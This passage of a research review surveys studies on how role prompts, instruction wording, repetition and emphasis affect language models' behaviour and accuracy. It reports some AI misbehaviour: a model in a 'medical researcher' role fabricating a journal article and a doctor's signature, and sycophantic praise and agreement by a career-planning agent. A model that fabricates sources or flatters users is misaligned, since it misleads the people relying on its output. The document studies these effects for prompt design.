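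The role did not deepen Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, and they became less complete. Ji and colleagues report deeper answers from the other seven models, but Llama 3.3's one-point rise could also be due to chance. Depth rose less in the newer commercial models than in the Qwen models, so a developer cannot assume that a role will deepen a current model's answers.

All eight models followed instructions less reliably when given a role. They obeyed every rule in 75% to 89% of cases without a role, but in only 52% to 60% with one. The losses were largest for rules about the reply's content, such as required words, forbidden words and length, and smaller for rules about its outer structure, such as adding a title. In one case, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a "13th month" salary in German text and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model printed only the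 pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation containing four commas, and a note on the pattern's use, where it pointed out that the pattern itself had no commas, as the user had asked.

The change in unsupported details was much smaller, and in GPT-5.4 the score improved slightly. But in direct comparisons on six of the models, the judge preferred the reply with the role on this measure only 22% to 36% of the time. Ji and colleagues examined 321 failures by Qwen3.5 397B in a role, 7.3% of its replies. About a third were unsupported statistics, and a quarter were names of people, institutions or other entities. In an extreme case, the model first refused to write a medical case study because the images it was supposed to cite did not exist. As a "medical researcher" it wrote the study, and in later turns it added a made-up journal article and a doctor's signature.

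### Is the extra length responsible?

Models wrote longer replies when given a role, which gave them more opportunity both to show expertise and to make things up. Ji and colleagues checked the effect of length in the Qwen models, whose replies grew the most. They compared only pairs of replies with similar lengths, and also used a regression that adjusts for the difference in length.

| Measure, on the 1-to-5 scale | All pairs | Similar length | Regression |
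|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Procedural fidelity | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Non-fabrication | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

The extra length accounted for more than half of the gain in depth and all of the loss in non-fabrication. The role is still harmful, because it lengthened the reply and the user still receives the additional unsupported details. This suggests that a length limit could reduce those details, although the researchers did not test one.

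Answer length explained almost none of the drop in instruction following when a model was given a role. Across about 33,000 checks of individual rules, the odds that a model followed a rule were 0.124 times as high with a role as without one, and 0.127 times as high after adjusting for length. Asking for shorter answers is therefore unlikely to restore compliance with exact rules.

### How far to trust the judge

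All the measures except instruction-following depend on an AI judge. To check the judge, three people answered the same questions about 100 pairs of replies, without knowing which reply had the role. Ji and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with the three people was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, and the people's agreement with one another was 0.62. Agreement was high for depth and procedural fidelity but moderate for non-fabrication, so the direction of the non-fabrication result is more trustworthy than its size.

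The main judge was also one of the models under test. To check whether it favoured its own style, the researchers had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rescore 200 pairs of its replies. All of them found gains in depth and procedural fidelity and a loss in non-fabrication, but the gain in depth ranged from 0.37 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. Scores for the correctness of factual claims rose with the Qwen and Gemini judges and fell with GPT-5.4 and Claude. The study therefore gives good evidence that a role changes how models do a task, but no firm evidence that it makes their statements more accurate.

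The experiment has other limits. A simulated user wrote every message after the first, and the two conversations in a pair could diverge. Users had chosen the roles for their own requests, so the results may differ for a role that a developer writes into a system prompt. Hu and colleagues found that for models with extensive training on system prompts, such as Llama, a role helped more and did less damage in the system prompt than in the user's message.

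### Advice gains more than explanation

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* They asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question with no role, with a general expert role and with a more specific role from a library of 38. In one condition, a search program retrieved the specific role by its similarity to the question, and in another, Gemini Flash chose it from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

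The average scores were almost the same: 4.390 without a role, 4.373 with the general expert role and 4.382 with the role that Gemini chose. These averages hide opposite changes in depth and clarity. With the role Gemini chose, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 compared with no role, while accuracy barely changed. The general expert role had a smaller effect, with a depth score of 3.82 and a clarity score of 4.72.

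The effect of a role depended on the kind of question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers in the role that Gemini chose scored 4.40, against 4.38 without a role. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, they scored 4.32 against 4.44. Someone seeking advice may benefit from an expert's caution, while someone trying to understand a mechanism has more use for plain language. With one answering model and one AI judge, the 0.02-point gain on advice is too small to guide the choice of prompt, but the fall in clarity is large enough to matter.

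### Do the effects carry over to another model?

The differences between models in these studies raise the question of whether a developer can reuse a result after changing the model or the wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, examined this for 57 attributes of people, such as age, values and tolerance of risk. They gave a model a question with two possible answers, A and B, and measured

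effect = log odds of A with one value of the attribute − log odds of A with another value

They compared these effects before and after post-training in seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In two of the models, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, using a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task predicted the answers to new questions significantly better than the simplest assumption, that post-training multiplies all the effects by the same number. A persona's effects can therefore follow a pattern that a researcher can learn.

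The pattern transferred poorly between models. Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one model, adjusted their overall size to suit another and compared the predictions with those from a single multiplier. The borrowed pattern did worse in 40 of 42 combinations. A more flexible adjustment removed the losses, but borrowing still brought no significant benefit. The multipliers also transferred poorly when the model stayed the same but the prompt was reworded. In all six models tested this way, fitting new multipliers worked better than reusing the old ones. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did less harm.

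The surrounding text also mattered. In models that had only been pre-trained, a trait inside a full personal profile had just 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. These were small models choosing between two answers, and the attributes described kinds of people instead of experts, so the numbers do not apply directly to a reviewer role. They are still a reason to test a role in the full prompt that will contain it. Translating the role can also change the outcome. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) reports that Qwen3 performed worse with role prompts in Chinese than in some other languages, although it learned from large amounts of Chinese text.

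### Changing knowledge and changing how a task is carried out

On the mixture account, a line such as "You are a cardiologist" changes which answers are probable, though it adds no facts about the heart. For example, a model may have learned that large amounts of fluid are risky after a brain injury but omit this from a general answer about sepsis, because most general accounts of sepsis omit it. A specialist role makes the warning more likely to appear. The role affects which facts the answer includes, which points it emphasises and how far the analysis goes, as well as the tone and vocabulary.

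Multiple-choice questions leave little room for either change, because the model has to pick one option and new priorities do not help if it never learned the relevant fact. This also explains why ignorant roles have clearer effects than expert ones. A toddler role can make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right, but an expert role cannot supply missing information. An expert role can raise accuracy only if the model has learned something it does not use by default, which may be what happened with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

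Register seems to be easier to change than perspective and judgement. Ji and colleagues also scored the style of the replies that had a role. Seven of the eight models scored between 87 and 93 out of 100 for suitable register, but between 68 and 80 for reflecting the role's perspective and judgement. The eighth, Llama 3.3, scored 76 and 47. The human scorers agreed poorly with the judge about register, so the gap is only suggestive. The gap is consistent with Askell and colleagues' worry that a prompt may produce a facade.

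These results don't show that the role itself is necessary. Ji and colleagues compared a role with no role, as did Xiao and colleagues, but neither team tested a prompt that described the same conduct directly, for example by asking for trade-offs and unusual cases. If a role works by changing priorities, stating those priorities might work as well, possibly with fewer side effects.

### The role line of a review prompt

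Checking figures against tables requires accuracy, which a role does not reliably improve. Deciding which weaknesses matter and how they affect the conclusions is closer to what Ji and colleagues call expert depth, which a role improved in most of their models. A review prompt should therefore use behavioural instructions for the checks and a role, if at all, to set the standard of judgement. None of these studies tested whether a reviewer role helps a model find more real flaws.

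The role line should contain only what bears on the task. Consider this one:

> You are Dr Margaret Hale, a world-renowned statistician with thirty years' experience and a passion for rigour.

The name is the kind of irrelevant detail that lowered accuracy in the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, and the praise describes no conduct. If the report is about marine biology, the specialism may also be wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals show what a mismatch can do. A safer version is:

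> You are refereeing this report for a journal in its field.

This states the setting and the standard, and it suits a report on any subject. It is also short, which limits the loss of recall that Hu and colleagues found with long descriptions. For the same reason, a role that is ignorant of the subject, such as a puzzled layperson, is a poor choice for checking facts, even if the aim is to find unclear passages.

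A referee persona has likely drawbacks that the prompt can reduce. Referees often cite other research, so a model in that role may invent references. The prompt can require the model to tie every objection to a passage in the report and forbid it to cite outside sources it has not opened. A word limit may also help, since the extra unsupported details came with extra length. If the report's writers are not specialists, the prompt should ask for plain language to offset the loss of clarity.

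Exact output rules are the hardest to combine with a role. Suppose another program reads the review and requires a fixed number of findings, each with a page number and one of three severity labels. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that a role makes the model more likely to break such rules, and that shortening the review will not help much. The developer could use a program to reject reviews with format errors, or make a second request, without a role, to reformat the finished review. It may be better to leave out the role line on a model that behaves like Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost 17 points of instruction following and gained no depth.

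## How should the wanted behaviour be described?

The wording of a behavioural instruction affects how much the model has to infer and whether a reader can tell if it complied. The evidence favours asking for concrete steps that have visible results in the reply, although most of it comes from conversations and short answers rather than reviews of documents. Each extra instruction also makes the model less likely to follow them all.

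### Four wordings of one instruction

The referee example includes the line "For each main conclusion, name the evidence and decide whether it is strong enough." The table shows four rewrites of it.

| Wording | Example | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Be rigorous about the report's conclusions. | What a rigorous reviewer does |
| Prohibition | Do not accept a conclusion just because the report states it confidently. | What to do instead, and when to accept a conclusion |
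| Procedure | List each main conclusion. Under each, quote the evidence for it, then say whether it supports the conclusion fully, partly or not at all. | How much evidence counts as full support |
| Instruction with its reason | Decide whether the evidence for each main conclusion is strong enough, because a health authority will act on this report without seeing the data. | Which steps to take, and which errors could do harm |

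A model can respond to "be rigorous" by sounding stern, and the user then has no specific failure to point to. A prohibition rules out one response but allows many others, such as hedging about every claim. If a procedure requires the model to quote each flawed passage, a missing quotation is obvious. But a procedure covers only what its writer foresaw, and some flaws, such as the lack of a control group, are not in any passage the model could quote. Giving the reason for an instruction can help with such cases. If the prompt says that a health authority will act on the report, the model can infer that a wrong dose in a footnote matters, even though it is not a main conclusion. A writer can also combine these approaches, for example by giving a procedure and one sentence on its purpose.

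### Broad and specific targets

Specific instructions might be harder to follow than broad ones because fewer replies satisfy them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested this on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They set targets at three levels of specificity. In one example, the broad aim was to express autonomy, the manner was to present decisions as self-made, and the detail was to include the word "self-authored". GPT-4.1 mini gave each reply three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the user's request and reading fluently. The researchers combined these into a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

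Prompting worked at least as well for specific targets as for broad ones. Describing the target in the prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's average score from 1.19 to 2.96 for broad aims, from 1.18 to 3.21 for manners and from 0.07 to 3.12 for details. The gain was largest for details because the model almost never produced them by default. A common method of steering activations did about as well as prompting on broad aims but scored below 0.1 on details. Each test involved only one target and one reply, and including a given word is much easier than judging evidence.

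### Rules that a reader can check

In a real deployment, the kind of rule made a large difference. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, audited 17,930 conversation turns from a randomised trial of career planning. Participants spent four days either talking to a GPT-4o agent or answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. The trial team ran it first with students and then with a national sample, and rewrote the agent's system prompt in between. Two people coded a sample of turns, and language models that agreed well with them coded the rest.

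| Behaviour | First prompt | What the agent did | Second prompt | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Avoid long responses | 24% of turns had at most two sentences | One or two sentences | 72% had at most two |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | 20% of turns | No instruction | 8% |
| Praise | Do not overdo it | 84% of turns | Do not be overly agreeable or validate automatically | 52% |
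| Challenge | No instruction | 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |
| Several questions at once | Ask one at a time | 39% of turns | No limit | 42% |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that a reader could check from the transcript. The clearest evidence is that adding an instruction to challenge people left the rate of challenges at about 1%. Under the second prompt, the agent never challenged 55% of participants. It also praised people at nearly the same rate whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or giving a minimal answer. Some of this praise was a brief opener such as "Great", but even without these openers, the agent praised participants in about a third of its turns.

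The agent did not always follow the rules, even when they were checkable. It often asked several questions at once despite the limit, and only 7% of sessions under the first prompt reached the required fifteen responses from the participant. The rules about manner may also have had an effect, since praise fell when the wording became firmer. But the participants changed along with the prompt, so the audit can't show what caused any of the differences.

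The instruction to challenge may have failed because it went against the model's agreeable default, rather than because it was vague. A sentence limit is neither vague nor contrary to that default, so the audit cannot separate the two causes. The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that vagueness alone is not enough to make an instruction fail, because broad aims worked well when the model had only one target.

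Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per reply. To provide challenge, they would give a second model the sole job of producing one counterpoint per session. They did not test either change, and claim only that someone would notice if it failed. A review prompt could similarly replace "be critical" with "Under each main conclusion, state the strongest objection, or write 'none found'." Allowing "none found" matters because a compulsory objection would encourage the model to invent one.

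An instruction that the model follows can still be a bad one. In one study, the prompt directed the agent to press participants for decisions, and those who received more of these demands reported more doubt about their careers at the end. The amount of praise did not predict any outcome. The demands may not have caused the doubt, since people who were already undecided may have drawn more of them. Still, the correlation is a reason to measure how an instruction affects users as well as whether the model follows it.

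### Turning statements into questions

Another way to reduce sycophancy is to change the input that provokes it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, began with 40 yes-or-no questions that reasonable people could disagree on. The questions concerned hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. The researchers used a model to turn each one into ten statements, which varied in three ways:

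- **Certainty:** a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") or a conviction ("I am convinced that…").
- **Perspective:** for beliefs and convictions, "I" or "the user".
- **Direction:** the claim or its negation.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of 440 prompts ten times, in 150 to 200 words. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum score of 15.

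Sycophancy was close to zero in answers to questions and 24 percentage points higher in answers to statements. Among the statements, it rose from plain claims to beliefs to convictions, with most of the increase between plain claims and beliefs. First-person wording also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then tested whether rewriting a statement as a question would help. In the one-step version, the system prompt told the model to repeat the user's statement as a question and answer that. In the two-step version, one model wrote the question and passed it to another model to answer. The rival instruction told the model to repeat the statement and respond "without being sycophantic", and a control prompt asked only for the repetition and response. The researchers analysed the scores with an ordered logistic model, in which

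log odds of a score above *k* = *η* − *c*ₖ

Here *c*ₖ is a threshold for each score *k*, and *η* is the sum of the effects of the prompt, topic, answering model, grader and length. The difference between two prompts' coefficients is therefore a difference in log odds. The last column gives each prompt's difference from the control as an odds ratio.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Coefficient | Relative odds of a higher sycophancy score |
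|---|---|---|
| Repeat it and respond (control) | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Repeat it and respond "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turn it into a question and answer, one step | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Turn it into a question and answer, two steps | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The plain prohibition roughly halved the odds, but both reframings reduced them further. The UK AI Security Institute's research summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, suggests that models agree more when they infer that a user is more strongly committed to a view. A question removes that cue, while the prohibition relies on the model to resist it. The two-step version probably works best because the answering model never sees the original statement, which remains in the context in the one-step version.

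The graders looked for excessive agreement, and a question contains no stated opinion to agree with, so some of the drop in sycophancy may come from how the graders measured it. None of the questions had a clear correct answer, so the study does not show that reframing makes answers more accurate. The rival instruction was only three words long, and a detailed procedure might have done as well as the reframings.

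In a review, the method would turn "Our programme halved absences" into "Did the programme halve absences?" A behavioural section could include "Restate each main conclusion as a yes-or-no question before assessing it." A reader can check whether the model has done this, but the researchers did not test it on documents.

### Presenting one's own work as someone else's

Some users try to remove the personal cue by denying that they wrote the work. In *When you should lie to the language model*, Goedecke recommends telling the model "I did not write this blog post, I'm reviewing it for somebody else", and adding that it may be as critical as necessary. Goedecke found that asking for critical feedback in the system prompt didn't work very well. Before the new wording, the model opened with praise; afterwards, it spent the whole reply on detailed criticism.

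This is anecdotal evidence from Goedecke's blog posts, which give no measurements. The prompt also combines two changes, a different author and permission to be critical, so either could be responsible. An increase in criticism also doesn't necessarily mean that its quality improved.

The closest test of Goedecke's method is another experiment by Dubois and colleagues, in which the model restated "I believe" as "the user believes" before answering. This reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score by 21%, compared with 50% for the plain instruction not to be sycophantic. The weak result doesn't settle whether Goedecke's method works, because "the user believes" still attributes the view to the person who will read the answer. A developer can avoid the lie by saying in the system prompt that the user may not be the report's author, though nobody in these studies tested that wording.

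### Reasons and positive wording

Anthropic's guide advises developers to explain their instructions. Its example replaces a bare ban on ellipses with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce them. The company says Claude can generalise from the explanation. The model might then also avoid other symbols that the engine can't read. Anthropic also recommends numbering steps when their order or completeness matters, and telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. For example, a developer would ask for flowing paragraphs rather than ban Markdown. The guide gives no measurements for any of this advice.

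Developers do not consistently follow the advice about positive wording. OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-6 contain many prohibitions, including lists of words and phrases to avoid. The available evidence does not support a general rule against prohibitions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while doing a second task. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for requirements that applied at the end of the answer, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. A ban on a particular word is precise, and the model can comply by leaving the word out, whereas "Do not be sycophantic" requires it to recognise sycophancy and find another way to respond.

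### The cost of adding instructions

Turning every vague trait into several concrete rules soon produces a long list. In IFScale (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), a test of long lists, 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Kutomanov reports that even the best model included only 68% of the words when given 500. Some reasoning models, such as o3, were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. When the lists were long, most errors were omitted instructions rather than instructions carried out wrongly.

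Kutomanov measured more precisely how many rules GPT-4o mini could follow, using rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules on things like word counts and required phrases, and counted only replies that obeyed every rule. By 80 rules, none of the models produced a fully compliant reply, whether the rules were in a list, a table or prose, and whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message.

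Perfect compliance disappears long before a model ignores most of its instructions. If a model follows each of *N* rules with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

*p*(all rules followed) = *q*^*N*

With *q* = 0.95, the chance that the model follows every rule is 60% for 10 rules, 36% for 20 and less than 2% for 80. A developer who needs every rule followed should therefore keep the list short or have a program check the output. One who can tolerate occasional omissions can use a longer list. These counts do not give a safe limit for a review prompt, because real rules differ in difficulty. For example, judging whether evidence is strong enough is harder than including a word.

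Writers can shorten a prompt by deleting rules that the model no longer needs. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5. It reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations but gives no scores. One deleted rule limited code comments to one short line. Its replacement tells the model to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

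This appears to conflict with Nepal and colleagues' advice, since the old rule was easier to check. But the old rule was wrong for complex code that needs longer comments, and Anthropic says newer models judge such cases better. The new rule still names a standard, the surrounding code, that a reader can compare the result with. It also doesn't have to overcome a tendency to please the user. A developer should be more cautious about deleting a rule against sycophancy, and first compare reviews with and without it.

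### When instructions contradict each other

Long prompts are also more likely to contain contradictions, especially when different people write the parts. In its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic found requests that combined "leave documentation as appropriate" with "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic says Claude can usually work out what the user wants but has to think harder. OpenAI warns that conflicting guidance can make GPT-6 Astra pause and stop work early.

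Models often resolve a contradiction without mentioning it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models system prompts that combined two opposing personas without saying which took priority. One of the eight pairs joined a supportive ally, who builds on what is right in a person's view, with a critic who presses on its weakest point. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models recognised the conflict in 72% of replies. During ordinary tasks, they said the personas were incompatible in only 22% of replies, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in the rest.

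The models took one side in 45% of the replies, blended the two in 30%, presented them separately in 23% and refused in 2%. Even among the blended replies, 35% leaned towards one persona. The order of the personas made little difference, but giving each persona its own labelled description led to more replies with separate viewpoints, and merging the descriptions without naming the personas led to more one-sided replies. A user who receives a mild review may therefore be unable to tell that an instruction to be supportive overrode an instruction to be critical.

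When two rules conflict, moving the more important one into the system prompt does not reliably make a model follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports tests of eight open models on 41 pairs of contradictory rules. Compared with keeping both rules in one place, putting a rule in the system prompt raised compliance with it in three models, by up to 45 percentage points, but lowered it in three others, by up to 29 points.

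OpenAI advises stating which instruction takes precedence. It also suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the instruction whenever guidance in a file makes it pause or depart from the user's intent. In a review prompt, the writer can often remove the conflict by giving each instruction its own subject. "Be supportive but critical" could become "Judge the conclusions by their evidence alone. Word your objections politely." The referee example is similarly ambiguous because it bans praise but also tells the model to say when a claim holds up. A model could treat saying so as praise and leave it out. Adding "Confirming a sound claim does not count as praise" would remove the ambiguity.

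## Does repeating or stressing an instruction help?

Repeating an instruction sometimes helps, depending on the model and on what the writer repeats. Giving the whole prompt twice makes models more accurate when they answer without reasoning first, but it does little for models that reason. There is hardly any evidence that restating a single instruction elsewhere in the prompt makes a current model follow it more reliably. Adding reminders during a long conversation has better support, because instructed behaviour can fade as the conversation goes on.

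### Giving the whole prompt twice

When an ordinary chat model processes a token, a mechanism called attention lets it use the activations of earlier tokens, but not later ones. Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes every name before it reaches the question. If the prompt appears twice, the second list comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when it processes those names.

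In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested whether repeating the prompt improves accuracy when models answer without reasoning first. They used seven sets of questions and seven models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran the three multiple-choice sets twice, once with the options before the question and once with the options after it, which made 70 comparisons. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of them and significantly reduced it in none, although the threshold for significance (*p* < 0.1) was looser than usual. On one task, which involved 50 names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

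Two results support this explanation. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, the order in which a single reading misses the most context. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gains did not come from the extra length.

The benefit almost disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Results improved in five of 28 comparisons, got worse in one and showed no significant change in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which already provides a second copy. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much seven reasoning models copied from their prompts. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, 20% to 44% of the three-item sequences in their reasoning also appeared in the prompt. Short overlaps can occur by chance, but with prompts of 64,000 tokens, more than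 half of the ten-item sequences in Qwen3.5 9B's reasoning also appeared in the prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, tested repetition with and without reasoning in Qwen2.5 32B. Repeating a text question raised the model's average score by 3.1 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.7 when the prompt allowed reasoning. In the related vision model, repeating both the image and the question raised the score by 1.3 points without reasoning and 1.4 with it. Written reasoning can go back over the text, but it cannot change the activations the model computed for the image before reaching the question. Repetition may therefore still be useful, even with reasoning, for a report whose evidence is in charts.

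### Partial copies and repeated assertions

A full copy is expensive for long prompts. The work of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling a prompt of *L* tokens raises it from *L*² to 4*L*². Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, repeated only a fraction *τ* of the tokens, which reduces the work to

(1 + *τ*)² × *L*²

With *τ* = 0.15, this is 1.32*L*². The method repeats the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict from the preceding text. A small added network identifies them during the first reading.

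On seven question sets, Qwen2.5 3B averaged 66.9% with the prompt given once, 68.5% with a full copy added and 68.3% with the partial copy. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the full copy lowered the score from 62.5% to 60.3%, while the partial copy raised it to 63.2%. Repeating random or easily predicted tokens worked much less well. Widjaja and colleagues did not test instructions about behaviour, but if the same were true of them, it would make sense to repeat only the unusual demands in a prompt.

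Repeating an assertion many times has a limited effect. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, gave six small open models a question followed by up to 1,000 copies of a statement in favour of one answer. Their mathematical argument relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In simplified form, ignoring the effects of distance, the result after *N* copies is

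(*w*₀*v*₀ + *N* × *w* × *v*) / (*w*₀ + *N* × *w*)

where *v* is the content of one copy, *w* its weight, and *v*₀ and *w*₀ the content and weight of the rest of the prompt. As *N* grows, the result approaches *v* and then stops changing. The model's preference between the two answers therefore also settles at a fixed value. If that value still favours the original answer, no number of copies will change it.

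The researchers estimated this final preference from the models' activations. Averaged over the models, the estimates predicted whether repetition changed the answer with about 80% to 86% accuracy. This agrees with the earlier argument that a repeated sentence is weak evidence about which character is speaking.

These experiments all measure answers to questions, not whether a model follows behavioural instructions. Repetition may help a model find the 25th name in a list more reliably without making it check more figures against their tables, so its effect on adherence has to be tested directly.

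### Restating an instruction at both ends

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to its 2025 model, advises developers whose prompts contain long material to put the instructions both before and after it. OpenAI found that this worked better than either position alone, and that instructions given only once worked better before the material than after it. The guide gives no figures. GPT-4.1 accepts up to a million tokens and does not reason before it answers, so the advice fits the mechanism above. Instructions at the start can influence how the model processes the material, and the copy at the end is close to the reply.

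The guide's sample prompt for a programming agent repeats itself much more. It tells the model several times to test its work and, partly in capitals, to continue until it has solved the problem. OpenAI reports that including three short instructions (to keep going, to use tools instead of guessing, and to plan) raised GPT-4.1's score on a test of repairing real software by nearly 20%, but this result doesn't show whether repeating them helps. The same guide says that a single firm sentence is almost always enough to correct an unwanted behaviour.

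By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped repeating tool instructions in Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and kept them only in the tool descriptions. It had repeated them because earlier Claude models sometimes needed to see an instruction more than once, or were more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context. The change was part of a cut of over 80% to the system prompt, which caused no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding evaluations.

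The cut is good evidence that Claude Code did not need its repeats, but it does not isolate their effect, because Anthropic also removed strict rules and moved its detailed code review instructions into separate files that the model opens when it needs them. A coding evaluation would also probably not detect whether the model had become a milder reviewer.

The two companies' advice is less contradictory than it looks. OpenAI was describing an older, non-reasoning model and a prompt with a long document between the two copies of the instructions. Anthropic was describing newer models and instructions duplicated across a system prompt and its tools. A developer who gives a current model a very long report could reasonably test repeating the key instruction after the report, but there is little reason to repeat an instruction within a short behavioural section.

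### Does position affect adherence?

McMillan (2026) measured adherence in 1,650 Claude Code sessions in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. McMillan used a file of standing instructions to tell the model to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment never appeared in sessions without the file, so every occurrence was a response to the instruction.

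In the main test, the instruction was at one of five positions in a file of 250 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it for 67.7% of functions when it was near the top, and for 61.8% to 64.0% at the other positions. This difference could be due to chance, and the experiment rules out a position effect of more than about six percentage points. Adherence also didn't change detectably when the file grew from 25 to 500 lines. The task mattered much more, with adherence at 71% when the model built a new page of charts and 45% when it reorganised an existing menu.

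McMillan did not test repetition. But a second copy of an instruction at the end of a file would help most if instructions worked better there than at the beginning, and McMillan found no sign that they do. Even 500 lines are short compared with a million tokens, so OpenAI's advice may still hold for much longer prompts.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested repetition as one of four ways to place an instruction. Shin told six older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to check 50 files one at a time, although they had a tool that could process the whole batch at once. Across 192 sessions, the instruction appeared in the system prompt, in the user's message, or in a tool's output, or it was repeated. Placement explained 8.9% of the variation in compliance, and the framing of the request explained 35.8%. Repetition can account for only part of the 8.9%, because that figure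 covers all four placements. Some of the rest comes from instructions in tool output, which the models followed 26% of the time, against 55% elsewhere.

These results bear on the last sentence of the referee example, which restates the demands to check every figure and judge each conclusion by its evidence. The repeat may be unnecessary, because the section is only a few lines long and a reasoning model may well restate the instructions as it reasons. But "above all" also tells the model which instructions matter most. A developer could instead put the two demands first and call them the priorities, which would keep that information without the repeat.

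### Stressing an instruction

Writers also stress instructions with capitals, words such as "must" and "never", or demands for great care. Capitals can draw a model's attention if they stand out from the surrounding text. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) measured how well a model's focus matched a chosen word in 500 sentences. Three schemes that used capitals to set the word apart scored 35%, 93% and 93%, while three that treated the whole sentence alike scored 11% to 13%. A prompt written mostly in capitals therefore gains little from them. The experiment measured attention to a word, and a model can attend to a rule without obeying it.

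Insistent wording can make a model do more work. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested instructions to think deeply, be as certain as possible and consider several approaches. Every paraphrase of these instructions increased reasoning on every model tested, while other text of the same length barely changed it. A concise request for several approaches tripled the reasoning, and a verbose one multiplied it by 6.7. Moving the request from the start to the end had a smaller effect, lowering the multiplier from 5.2 to 4.3. Extra reasoning takes time and money, and these figures do not show that it improved the code.

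Stricter wording does not necessarily make a model more obedient. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) planted rules in source texts and varied how strictly they were worded. The larger models followed a rule 97% to 98% of the time even when it said only "prefer", so stronger wording could add almost nothing. Smaller models were more sensitive to presentation. Llama 3.1 8B followed a rule 56% of the time when it was a single line and 88% of the time when it was a full paragraph. Because the rules were inside documents, these percentages may not apply to a system prompt.

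Stressing an instruction works better when the emphasis adds information. Geng and colleagues gave models contradictory formatting rules and also tried explicitly marking one rule as the priority. With the guidance in the system prompt, marking the rule raised GPT-4o's compliance with it from 37% to 71% and Llama 70B's from 33% to 76%. Moving the guidance to the user's message changed compliance much less. A review prompt is therefore likely to benefit more from "If politeness and accuracy conflict, put accuracy first" than from "BE CRITICAL", because the first instruction specifies which goal takes priority.

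Shin found a similar benefit from naming the unwanted shortcut, though not in every model. None of the 60 sessions complied when the request was simply to check the files. When the request explicitly ruled out reading them in a batch, compliance was at least 90% in four models, but only 10% in Llama 3.3 70B and zero in GPT-4o.

### Why old emphasis makes newer models over-apply a rule

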